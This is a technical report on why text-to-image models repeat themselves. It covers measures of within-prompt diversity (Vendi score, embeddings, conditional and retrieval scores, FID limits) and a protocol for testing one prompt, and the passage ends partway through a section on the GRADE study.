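# Why text-to-image systems repeat themselves: near-identical outputs for one prompt and recurring scenes across prompts

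## Prompts, seeds and what counts as collapse

Text-to-image systems produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The noise is new on each run, but the pictures can still repeat in two ways. Some prompts produce nearly the same picture every time, and some scenes appear in response to many prompts that don't describe them. People often treat these as one problem, although a system can have either without the other.

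*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2 with the prompt "A cat is curled up next to a light teddy bear." The prompt leaves open the breed, furniture, lighting and camera angle, but these came out much the same from one picture to the next. The paper also measured variety across 50 everyday captions, with ten pictures for each, using the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. The average score was 2.37 or 2.16, depending on the software used to judge similarity, so ten pictures had, on average, only about as much variety as two distinct images.

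GPT Image 2 is closed, so outsiders cannot see everything that changes between two requests. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two downloadable models, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell], for which the experimenter draws the noise directly. On both models, sets of four pictures from four independent draws had an average Vendi score of about 2.0, out of a maximum of 4. This score can't be compared directly with the 2.37 above because the set sizes and similarity measures differ. Both models were distilled, meaning they were trained to do in a few steps what another model does in many, so they may not be typical.

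### From noise to picture

Training begins with real pictures and captions. The trainer mixes a picture $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ at a chosen strength:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

At small $t$ the picture is nearly clean. At the final step $T$ almost nothing of it is left. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and learns to predict the noise. Generation then runs the process backwards:

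1. A text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding $c$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A random number generator, started from a number called the seed, fills a blank array with noise. This array is $x_T$.
3. The network estimates how much of the current array is noise, given $c$. The sampler removes part of that estimate, which leaves a slightly cleaner array, and repeats.
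4. After the last step, a decoder usually expands the result from a compressed form, the latent, into pixels.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, give a formula for one pass through step 3 that can be shortened to

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,x_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's noise estimate, which depends on the current array, the step number and the embedding $c$. The step's noise level determines the weights $a_t$ and $b_t$, and $z_t$ is fresh noise that some samplers add back, in an amount set by $\sigma_t$. Flow models, a closely related type that includes the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 families, predict a direction instead of the noise. *Breaking the Lock-in* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2026) gives each step as $x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\, v_\theta(x_k, t_k; c)$, which moves the current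 array a short way in the predicted direction. Most systems of both types also apply guidance, a setting that pushes every step harder towards the prompt.

The seed determines the starting noise $x_T$ and any fresh noise the sampler adds along the way, so the same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture. If the sampler adds no noise, the picture is a fixed function $G(x_T, c)$ of the starting noise and the prompt $c$. Two pictures from the same prompt can then differ only because of $x_T$, and a repeating prompt is one for which changing $x_T$ barely changes the picture.

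How much a new seed ordinarily changes a picture depends on what counts as a change. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) found a median squared error of about 1 between latents when the seed changed, against about 0.25 when one style word changed. That measure compares latents position by position, so the same cat moved to the left registers as a large change. By contrast, *VisualPrompter* (2025) found that five seeds gave nearly identical scores for how well pictures matched their prompts, which it attributes partly to seeds affecting layout but hardly affecting content. Those scores are averages over a thousand prompts, which would be steady in any case, so they are weak evidence about any one prompt.

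### Defining collapse

Running a system on one prompt with every possible noise and tallying the results would give a probability distribution over images, written $p(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt})$. Within-prompt diversity is the spread of that distribution. Nobody can run every noise, so in practice people estimate it from a handful of seeds.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a test. They generate $K$ pictures from independent noises, four in their main experiments, and average the similarity $s$ over all pairs:

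$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} s\left(x^{(i)}, x^{(j)}\right)$$

If $\bar{s}$ reaches a chosen threshold, the prompt counts as collapsed on that model. Collapse depends on the model as well as the prompt. Prompts that collapsed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave much weaker agreement between seeds on version 2.1, and the reverse held too. The team also trained four small models with the same data and design, changing only the random seeds of the training runs, and the inputs that collapsed most on one did not collapse comparably on the others. To bring collapse on quickly, they had shown the models 500 of the training images about ten times as often as the rest, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common collapse is.

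A similarity threshold alone can't identify collapse, because low variety is a fault only relative to how much variety a prompt's outputs should have. Twenty near-identical images of a red disc on a white field are all correct results for "the flag of Japan". "A city" could be Lagos at noon, Venice in fog or a car park in a Midlands suburb, so twenty views of the same glass towers at dusk would be a failure as a set, even though each one fits the prompt.

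One possible baseline for judging collapse is the variety of real pictures. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026) defines mode collapse this way, as a model concentrating probability on a few plausible outcomes while under-representing other valid ones in the data. Triaridis and colleagues made an unusually clean comparison of this kind, using text instead of images. They asked a language model for realistic weather reports for ten cities, then checked how many of the combinations of temperature, sky, wind and rain in the real 2017 records appeared in the reports. The reports covered 21% of them. Reports written to specifications drawn from real weather statistics covered 83%, so the fair benchmark was 83% rather than 100%.

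Pictures rarely come with records like that, which makes a different standard attractive. Kwon and colleagues define diversity as variation in whatever the prompt does not specify, such as layout or style, while the requested content stays the same. If most photographs of a landmark are taken from the same viewpoint, a model that reproduces that pattern matches the data but is still too narrow for a prompt that doesn't specify a viewpoint. For judging repetition, the wording of the prompt seems the better guide, so the working definition of prompt-specific collapse is very low within-prompt diversity for a prompt that many different images would satisfy. In such cases, $p(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt})$ is concentrated almost entirely on a small cluster of similar pictures, while the set of acceptable pictures is wide.

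Collapse is harder to judge with longer prompts, because extra detail should narrow the results. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) expresses this using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next picture is, which is no higher for a long prompt than for a short one. This holds on average, but not for every added phrase. A model that nearly always draws a dog for "an animal" may produce more varied pictures for "an animal other than a dog". The paper's more telling observation is that adding soft daylight and a silk-shimmering gown to a prompt also stopped the hairstyle and background from varying, though the prompt had mentioned neither. The gown should vary less because the prompt describes it, but the unrequested narrowing of the hairstyle is a loss of variety.

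A set of pictures can also vary in most features but repeat one. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) describes sets in which the background changes but the animal stays the same. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler version. One of its prompts, about a teacher and students communicating in a classroom, fits both a lecture with raised hands and a teacher leaning in to listen. Across 960 such situations and six system set-ups, the pictures kept favouring the same side of each cultural contrast, such as equality over hierarchy. Classroom pictures that differ in colour and shape could therefore pass a similarity test even if they all repeat that choice.

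### Four kinds of sameness

The cat and the teddy bear are an instance of prompt-specific collapse: one prompt, many seeds, one picture.

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "default images" for images that closely resemble each other although their prompts are unrelated. In the paper's example, the Tagalog word "pagpag", which names a dish made from scavenged leftovers, produces something like a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face, and other, unrelated words produce a similar image.

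A standard identity from information theory keeps these two apart. For a collection of prompts $C$ and the pictures $X$ they produce,

$$H(X) = H(X \mid C) + I(X; C)$$

The total variety of the pictures equals the average variety within each prompt plus the information that prompts and pictures share. Prompt-specific collapse lowers $H(X \mid C)$. Default images lower $I(X; C)$, because knowing the prompt helps less in guessing the picture. A system could return one picture per prompt, each different, and have no default images, or it could return a wide assortment of pictures unrelated to the prompt. So twenty seeds of a single prompt can't establish that a scene recurs across prompts.

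A shared style is less of a concern, because the subject still changes. *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026) describes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained to draw simple pictograms. It draws a street market, a footballer and a cup of coffee in the same style, as its makers intended. It would be repeating a motif, meaning a recurring subject or scene, if, for example, it drew both the footballer and the coffee in front of the same skyline.

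Model collapse is a separate problem, which *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises as a decline in variety when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. For example, a model might draw golden retrievers for 70% of requests for a dog. A successor trained on those pictures might draw them for 85%, and the share could keep rising in later models. Evidence for model collapse has to compare successive models. A single model can repeat itself on one prompt, and that repetition does not show whether generated pictures were in its training data.

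### Where the term "mode collapse" came from

The older phrase "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes pictures and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Simonen and colleagues credit Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors with first noting the problem. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. Once the generator produces a few pictures that the discriminator accepts, the training signal does little to push it toward the other peaks.

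Diffusion training, at least in its basic form, has no such shortcut. The loss averages over the whole training set, so a network that cannot denoise black cats has a higher loss on every image of one. Huang et al. and Ruan et al. both still describe diffusion models as less prone to mode collapse than GANs.

That expectation is reasonable, but it has limits. Many captions accompany only one training picture, and a model that fit the data perfectly would memorise that picture and return it every time it was given the caption. Developers also usually add guidance, distillation and tuning towards pictures that people like. SDXL-Turbo, for example, was made with adversarial diffusion distillation, which brings back a discriminator. The problem also occurs outside diffusion models. *DiverseVAR* (2025) reports a lack of per-prompt diversity in autoregressive image models, which build a picture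 by predicting successive parts or scales of it.

### When the system rewrites the prompt

Hosted products often change the user's prompt before the image model receives it, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected prompts that language models had rewritten for DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Imagen's rewriter expanded "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, and even specified the man's light blue linen shirt. If every picture of a couple then shows a beach, the image model may just be following the rewritten prompt.

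A rewriter turns the distribution for the user's prompt $u$ into a mixture over possible rewrites $r$:

$$p(\text{image} \mid u) = \sum_r p(r \mid u)\, p(\text{image} \mid r)$$

Variety can now come from either factor. Ruan and colleagues consider an idealised case in which $n$ equally likely rewrites lead to equally varied sets of pictures that never overlap, and show that entropy rises by $\log n$. A rewriter that always chooses the beach has $n = 1$, so it adds no entropy, and its extra detail narrows what the image model can draw.

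In experiments, rewriting prompts has both increased and decreased the variety of images. Triaridis and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of their 50 captions anew for every image, and sent essentially the same rewrites to three generators. The Vendi score, one of their two measures, rose from 2.37 to 3.02 for GPT Image 2 and from 2.64 to 2.75 for FLUX.2-flex, but fell from 3.23 to 3.01 for Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5. Rewriting therefore doesn't reliably reduce repetition, and differences between two hosted products may be partly due to their rewriters.

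Rewriters can also make the same details recur *across* prompts. When Urman and colleagues set everyday prompts in Finland, words such as "snow" and "birch" appeared even in rewrites about advertising or politics. The recurring words for Saudi Arabia included "desert" and "palm". The team then gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that had no rewriter. Kangaroos and the outback were distinctive of the Australian pictures only when the prompts had been rewritten, which is good evidence that the rewriter introduced them. India was a partial exception, because the image models added some stock Indian details even with the original prompts.

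It is often hard to check whether a service has rewritten a prompt. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists the feature as on by default for several Imagen versions, and the service returns the rewritten text only when the original has fewer than 30 words. According to *imagen api*, an unofficial copy of Google's technical reference, the seed setting does not work while rewriting is on. xAI's service stopped returning its rewrites around March 2026, before Urman and colleagues could include it. Repeated requests to a hosted product therefore test the image model together with any rewriter. Testing the image model alone requires downloadable weights or a way to switch the rewriter off. If neither is available, the next best option is a record of the exact text used to generate each picture.

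## How to measure the diversity of one prompt's images

To measure within-prompt diversity, an experimenter generates $n$ images with different seeds, keeping the prompt, model version, guidance strength, number of steps and image size the same. An embedding model converts each image into an embedding, and software compares every pair of embeddings, which makes 190 pairs for 20 images.

The simplest summary of those comparisons is the mean pairwise distance, which is like the average similarity in Huang and colleagues' test for collapse but uses a distance instead. This is often the cosine distance, defined as one minus the cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) averages squared distances over 40 pictures for each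 of 25 prompts, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) does the same for 40 prompts with a different embedding. Even with the same embedding, two teams could report values that differ by a factor of two for the same pictures, because the squared Euclidean distance between embeddings of length 1 is exactly twice their cosine distance.

### What each embedding responds to

A distance between embeddings reflects only what the embedding model keeps from the picture. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is the most literal of the common choices. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) explains, LPIPS runs both pictures through a network trained to classify photographs, compares the activations from several layers and averages the differences over positions. It responds to texture, edges and local layout. Moving a cat to the left of the frame can therefore produce a large distance, though most people would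 call it the same picture. *CuRe* (2025), which tests pictures of cultural artefacts, treats high LPIPS across seeds as high diversity. This could overstate the diversity of a prompt's images when only the subject's position changes.

CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, so it responds to what captions mention, such as subject, setting and style. It is weaker on pose, exact layout and counts. Pictures from one prompt also fit roughly the same caption, so the distances between them fall in a narrow range. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) made 20 pictures for each of 50 prompts and found an average cosine distance of 0.122. Selecting among nine candidates lowered this only to 0.119, which the paper presents as evidence that selection preserves diversity. Selection may well preserve it, but the CLIP distance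 might also have changed little if selection had made the poses more alike.

DINOv2 was trained on pictures without captions, and it responds to objects, their parts and their arrangement. Its training rewards similar embeddings for cropped and recoloured copies of one photograph, so it probably understates differences in framing and palette. DreamSim combines several networks and tunes them on people's similarity judgements of synthetic pictures. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses it to measure mid-level similarity, between raw pixels and the general subject. SSCD is an embedding built to detect copied images, so it can be used to find near-duplicates. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) reports both SSCD and DINOv2 results, which is sensible because these embeddings behave so differently.

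These metrics all give one number for overall similarity, but people often have no single judgment of overall similarity to compare it with. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026), annotators saw three pictures and picked the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting, pose or background. Two annotators agreed 67.5% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. DreamSim agreed with an annotator 50.5% of the time and LPIPS 46.2%. Both metrics give the same answer whichever respect is named, which makes the comparison a little unfair to them but also limits their use for deciding whether a prompt's pictures vary in pose.

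The team trained a replacement, TPIPS, which takes the property to compare as a text input and came within 2.8 points of the agreement between annotators. It still confuses some properties. When comparing images by number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as closer to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things. The team first considered making its triplets by sampling one prompt repeatedly, but the images often varied too little, so it had to use a language model to vary the prompts.

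### The Vendi score

An average distance hides how the pictures group together. *The Vendi Score* (2022) borrows a remedy from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. The score needs a table of similarities $K$, with one row and one column per picture and 1s down the diagonal. Dividing the table by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ add up to 1, like the shares of $n$ species. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

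$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

It runs from 1, when all pictures are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. Sets of four show how it behaves:

| Four pictures | Eigenvalues of $K/4$ | Mean similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 2 |
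| Every pair at similarity 0.9 | 0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.9 | 1.42 |
| Every pair at similarity 1/3 | 0.5, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.33 | 3.46 |

For the row at 0.9, the largest eigenvalue is $(1 + 3 \times 0.9)/4 = 0.925$ and the other three are $(1 - 0.9)/4 = 0.025$. The large one contributes 0.072 to the entropy and each small one 0.092, for a total of 0.349, and $e^{0.349}$ is about 1.42.

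Two of the rows have the same mean similarity, 0.33, but different Vendi scores. A prompt that alternates between two fixed pictures scores 2, while a prompt that returns four moderately different ones scores 3.46. Anyone looking for collapse would want to tell these cases apart, but mean pairwise distance can't distinguish them.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested this weakness more widely. They compared 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items whose true ranking by diversity was known. The sets differed in how many categories they contained, how evenly items fell across the categories, or how far apart the categories were. They advise against mean pairwise distance and recommend graph entropy as the best single measure, followed by the Vendi score. On Wikipedia sentences, the two measures' average rank correlations with the true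 ranking were 0.88 and 0.77, respectively. The tests used simulated points and texts, in far larger sets than anyone makes from one prompt, so the result applies only loosely to twenty pictures of a cat.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the formula to a family of scores whose order sets how much weight small eigenvalues get. The order-2 score is $1/\sum \lambda_i^2$, which is about 1.17 for the set at similarity 0.9, compared with 1.42 for the usual order 1. Small eigenvalues often come from minor differences between near-copies, so order 2 is the stricter choice when those differences don't matter.

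### Words Worth a Thousand Pictures

In *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a scale that shows whether people would find a set of pictures alike, which readers can't tell from a Vendi score of 1.42 or a DreamSim distance of 0.3. The method is still useful, but the results for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Imagen and DALL-E 3 are out of date because they come from the versions available in early 2024.

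To choose a distance measure, they took 500 real user prompts for each system and made three triplets per prompt, each with a reference image and two alternatives from the same prompt. Five people chose which alternative looked more like the reference. DreamSim with a Euclidean distance matched the majority choice 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 72% to 76% for CLIP, 69% to 72% for LPIPS and 55% to 63% for raw pixels. The comparison did not include DINOv2.

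The team then converted the distances to percentiles. They generated 10,000 pairs of pictures per system from 1,000 prompts and recorded each pair's distance. A new pair's score is the fraction of those pairs that are farther apart, so a score of 0.85 means that the two pictures are more alike than about 85% of ordinary same-prompt pairs.

The last step was to label ranges of percentiles in words. Three people graded the similarity of each of 1,500 further pairs, and the team looked for the cutoffs that best reproduced the median grade. Scores below 0.2 meant no similarity, 0.2 to 0.4 low, 0.4 to 0.85 medium, and above 0.85 high. These bands matched the median grade for 78% of pairs, close to the 80% that individual people achieved. With DALL-E 3, the prompt "Orange ball against white background" scored 0.68, since orange could be a colour or a fruit. A longer version that specified a matte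 ball in the centre of a pure white background scored 0.99.

The team then used the scale to test how many seeds an artist can use before new pictures start to repeat old ones. They made 300 pictures for each of 50 prompts on each system. For a set of $k$ pictures, they found the most similar pair and noted the $k$ at which its average score passed 0.85. The abstract puts the limit at 10 to 50 seeds for Imagen and 50 to 200 for SDXL and DALL-E 3, while the introduction gives 10 to 20 and 100 to 200, respectively. The plotted curves cross 0.85 earlier, at 5 to 10 for Imagen and 50 to 100 for DALL-E 3. The limits are therefore approximate, but the order of the systems is the same throughout, and SDXL stayed more varied than Imagen when the team changed the guidance strength.

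The number of different pictures a prompt can give may be much larger than those limits. The closest pair gets closer as a set grows because there are more pairs to compare, with 45 among 10 pictures and 1,225 among 50. As in the birthday problem, if a prompt had $N$ equally likely pictures, the first repeat would arrive after about $1.25\sqrt{N}$ seeds. A first repeat at 10 seeds would then suggest around 64 different pictures, and one at 50 would suggest about 1,600. Real pictures are not equally likely, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a repeat within 50 seeds is compatible with a lot of variety. High average similarity is much stronger evidence of collapse than an early repeat.

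The paper also relates the score to the wording of prompts, using 20 pictures for each of 1,000 prompts. Pictures tended to be more alike for prompts with more words (a rank correlation of 0.30) and more concrete vocabulary (0.25), and less alike when the words had many senses (−0.18). These correlations are modest, and longer prompts also differ in other ways, so the team also tested 500 single-word prompts and found that concreteness and the number of senses still mattered. For example, "tomato" gave a narrower set of pictures than "saw", which can be a tool or a verb.

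### Separating the prompts from the model

Everything so far applies to pictures from one prompt. Researchers often pool pictures from thousands of prompts, and the pool's Vendi score depends heavily on how varied the prompts are. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) splits the score into two factors, much as entropy splits into the variety of pictures within prompts and the information the pictures share with the prompts.

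The method uses two tables, one for similarity between pictures ($K_X$) and one for similarity between their prompts ($K_T$). Multiplying the tables entry by entry, written $K_X \odot K_T$, gives a combined table in which two items count as similar only if both their pictures and their prompts are. The conditional score is the entropy of the combined table minus the entropy of the prompts, turned back into an effective number:

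$$\text{Conditional-Vendi} = \exp\Big(H\big(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X \odot K_T\big) - H\big(\tfrac{1}{n} K_T\big)\Big)$$

The ordinary Vendi score equals this multiplied by a second factor, Information-Vendi, which measures how far the pictures follow the prompts. A small case shows why the split is useful. Suppose two unrelated prompts receive two seeds each, and the letters stand for unrelated pictures:

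| Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Vendi | Conditional-Vendi | Information-Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | B, B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B | A, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B | C, D | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In the top row, each prompt produces a single picture repeatedly, and that picture differs between the two prompts. In the middle row, each prompt produces varied pictures, but both prompts produce the same set, as happens with default images. The ordinary score is 2 in both rows, and only the two factors distinguish them.

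Jalali and colleagues tested the idea by using SDXL to generate images of up to ten kinds of animal, sometimes from prompts that named the kind ("a wolf is drinking from a river") and sometimes from prompts that said only "an animal". Adding kinds raised the ordinary Vendi score in both cases. The conditional Vendi score rose clearly when the prompts didn't name the kind, but only slightly when they did.

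The conditional score adds nothing for a single prompt, because every entry of $K_T$ is 1 and the score reduces to the ordinary one. It is meant for large pools with one picture per prompt, where similar prompts take the place of repeated seeds. It also needs a lot of data. A simplified version stabilized before 15,000 pictures, but the full version had not stabilized at 25,000.

### Comparing with real pictures

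None of these scores shows how much variety there *should* be. Retrieval-based scores add a reference set for comparison, usually of real pictures. *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) finds the nearest reference picture for each generated one and counts how many different reference pictures come up. The paper compares this to rolling a die that supposedly has 1,000 sides. If 1,000 rolls give only ten different results, the die probably has far fewer sides than that.

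Some misses are due to chance. A generator that could reach $s$ reference pictures, all equally often, would hit on average

$$s\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right)^{n}\right)$$

of them in $n$ tries, so even a perfect generator with 100 to find would hit only about 63 in 100 tries. The Image Retrieval Score works backwards from the number of hits to the most likely $s$, with a confidence interval. If 40 generated cups matched only 12 of 200 photographs of cups, the estimate would be that the system reaches 12 or 13 of them, about 6%, however many seeds it gets.

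Embeddings are a problem here too. When the team compared real pictures with other real pictures, far fewer matched than should have with every embedding it tried, because some pictures are the nearest neighbour of very many others. To correct for this, the team divides the result for generated pictures by the result for real ones to get the final score. It tested the score by removing classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the score fell roughly in line with the number of classes left.

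The reference set also determines what kind of diversity the score measures. In a text-to-image test, the team built the reference set by prompting DeepFloyd IF for equal numbers of men and women in various jobs. Images from prompts that named only the job reached about 50% of the reference diversity, roughly what a system would score if it drew one sex well and never the other. The prompt for a human produced only women. The test measured gender balance, so a system could score well even if it drew every teacher at the same blackboard.

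### Why Fréchet Inception Distance can miss collapse

The best-known measure that uses real pictures is Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It pools all the generated pictures, often 50,000 of them, and summarises their embeddings by a mean $\mu_g$ and a covariance $\Sigma_g$, which describes their spread. It does the same for the real pictures and compares the two summaries:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

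The pooled spread $\Sigma_g$ is the average spread within prompts plus the spread between the prompts' averages. If one prompt in a thousand starts producing the same picture every time, and that picture is close to the prompt's usual average, the average spread within prompts shrinks by about a thousandth, which is too little to notice.

FID can miss even total collapse, where a system always returns the same picture for a given caption. Suppose a test makes one picture for each of 30,000 captions. The collapsed system will still get a good FID as long as those pictures differ from each other in a realistic way. Because the test never uses a caption twice, no calculation on the pictures could distinguish this system from one whose pictures change with every seed.

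A low FID doesn't always indicate realism. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* measures FID against images from the original SDXL to see how far further training has moved the model. A low value would mean that the new images resemble SDXL's, including any repetition SDXL already had.

Dombrowski and colleagues show that FID can change little while the retrieval score changes a lot. Among models of one family trained on ImageNet, FID improved from 3.79 for the smallest to 2.92 for the second largest, while the retrieval score rose from 46% to 77%. The three models with the highest Vendi scores had the three lowest retrieval scores. One likely reason is that the Vendi scores were computed on images pooled from many classes. A model that always draws the same typical dog and the same typical lorry keeps the two classes far apart, which raises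 the pooled score even though there is no variety within each class. The two scores also used different embeddings, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Counting kinds of cup

People can judge diversity directly, but only if the question is specific. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, pairs each everyday subject with one attribute that should vary, such as the material of a coffee cup or the colour of an apple. The researchers used a language model to propose the pairs, then removed five ambiguous ones, leaving 86.

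The researchers first tested their questions on pairs of picture sets where the more diverse set, if either, was known. Raters saw the two sets side by side and chose the more diverse one or called them equal. When the question named no attribute, they were right 30.0% of the time with four pictures per set and 26.7% with eight, which is about chance. Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 82.5% and 53.3%, respectively. For the larger sets, asking raters to count the different kinds in each set before choosing raised it further, to 77.9%. Without a named attribute, people apparently mix up different kinds of variety, so a general impression that pictures "all look the same" is weaker evidence than it seems.

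Counting can miss differences that a set of images was built to show. In one set meant to show chairs in eight materials, every rater counted only three or four, because iron, aluminium and other metals looked alike. The lower count is arguably right, since the aim is to measure *visible* variety.

The main study collected 24,591 judgements, including pilots, on pictures from five systems, which allow a direct check of the Vendi score. Excluding ties, the score picked the same set as the raters about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to about 80% when the raters' counts differed by more than four. The Vendi score therefore detects large differences reasonably well but small ones poorly.

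Software can also do the counting. *Composing People Together* (2026) describes GRADE, a 2024 measure in which a language model lists a prompt's relevant attributes, a second model answers questions about them for each picture, and the score reflects how widely the answers spread. *Composing People Together* excludes its most detailed prompts from the diversity results because they leave little free to vary. *T-DIG* (2026) computes a Vendi score from TPIPS similarities for one named attribute. Errors in the model that analyzes the pictures affect both scores, so a sample is worth checking by eye.

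### What can distort a score

Broken pictures raise diversity scores. Four identical pictures of a cat have a Vendi score of 1. If one is so garbled that its embedding has nothing in common with the others, the score rises to 1.75. If two are garbled in different ways, it reaches 2.83, and the mean distance rises from 0 for the identical pictures to 0.83. Pictures that ignore the prompt have the same effect. A system that fails often can therefore seem more creative than one that works, and a change that raises the diversity score may only be adding errors. *T-DIG* also reports how well pictures match their prompts, so readers can see whether higher diversity came with a worse match.

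The Vendi score can change with the number of pictures even if the system doesn't. If every pair of pictures has similarity 0.9, the score is 1.42 for 4 pictures, 1.60 for 8, 1.97 for 40 and 2.40 for 256. A system that alternates evenly between two unrelated pictures scores 2 at all of these sizes, so it looks more diverse than the first system at 40 pictures and less diverse at 256. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* uses 8 pictures per prompt, while *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) uses 128 or 256. Because the score depends on sample size, *Beyond the Dirac Delta* keeps the number of pictures equal within each comparison. Mean pairwise distance has the advantage that its expected value doesn't depend on $n$.

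Small samples can also miss less common scenes. If a prompt returns one scene 90% of the time, a test with four seeds will produce only that scene in 66% of cases. With 20 seeds this falls to 12%, and with 40 to 1.5%.

The choice of embedding can change which systems seem to differ in diversity. In the DeepMind comparison, Vendi scores computed with Inception, an older image classifier, were significantly higher for Imagen 3 than for Flux 1.1 and DALL-E 3. With an embedding that also received the name of the attribute, the scores of the three systems did not differ significantly. No embedding reversed a conclusion reached by the human raters.

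The Vendi score also depends on the similarity formula. Some studies use cosine similarity, and others use a Gaussian formula with an adjustable width. A small enough width makes any set of different pictures look unrelated, which pushes the score towards $n$, and a large enough width pushes it towards 1. A Vendi score published without its embedding, similarity formula and sample size can't be compared with other scores.

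### A protocol for one prompt

There is no agreed cutoff for collapse, so the steps below compare the prompt's images with those from control prompts. They suit a single prompt on a single system.

1. Before making any pictures, list three to five attributes that the prompt leaves open. For "a cup" these might be material, shape, background and camera angle. If the list is empty, the prompt can't show collapse.
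2. Record the model version, sampler, number of steps, guidance strength and picture size. Switch off any prompt rewriter, or save the exact text it produces for each picture.
3. Choose 40 seeds in advance and keep every result. Discarding dull pictures, or stopping once the set looks repetitive, biases the outcome.
4. Make 40 pictures for each of two controls with the same settings. One control should specify almost everything, like the matte orange ball in the centre of a white background. The other should be a prompt that is known to vary on that system.
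5. Have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test mark each picture as intact or broken, and as matching the prompt or not. Don't use an attractiveness score for this, since it could remove unusual pictures that are perfectly good. Report the failure rate, then compare equal numbers of the remaining pictures.
6. Compute the mean pairwise DreamSim distance and the Vendi score with DINOv2. Look at the whole spread of distances as well as the average, because two tight clusters and one loose cluster can have the same mean.
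7. Count the values of each listed attribute, and note the share of the most common one. Thirty-eight white ceramic mugs and two glass ones are very different from an even split, though both sets contain two kinds.
8. Repeat the test with 40 new seeds. The 780 pairs in one set all come from the same 40 pictures, so they are not 780 independent observations, and a second set gives a more honest idea of the error.
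9. Call the prompt collapsed if both embeddings place it close to the fully specified control, most of the listed attributes hardly vary, and the second set agrees. If the embeddings and the counts disagree, publish the pictures with both results.

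## Repeated sampling: which models and prompts vary least

The most direct test for collapse is to generate many images with the same model and prompt and see how much they differ. With enough images, this shows whether they repeat, in which attributes, and how strongly. It can't show why, because models that differ in variety almost always also differ in training data, size, tuning and default sampler settings, and any of these could be the reason.

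### Twelve models and a hundred everyday things

In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) ran one of the broadest tests of ordinary prompts. They chose 100 everyday concepts, such as a cookie or a suitcase, and had a language model write six prompts for each. Half of the prompts put the concept in a familiar setting and half in an odd one, such as a volcano crater for the cookie. Twelve open models each made 100 images per prompt. For each image, GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, then answered about four questions on the concept, such as what shape the cookie was.

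The score for a prompt and an attribute is the entropy of the answers, divided by the highest entropy they could have:

$$\hat H = \frac{-\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)}{\log_2 |V|}$$

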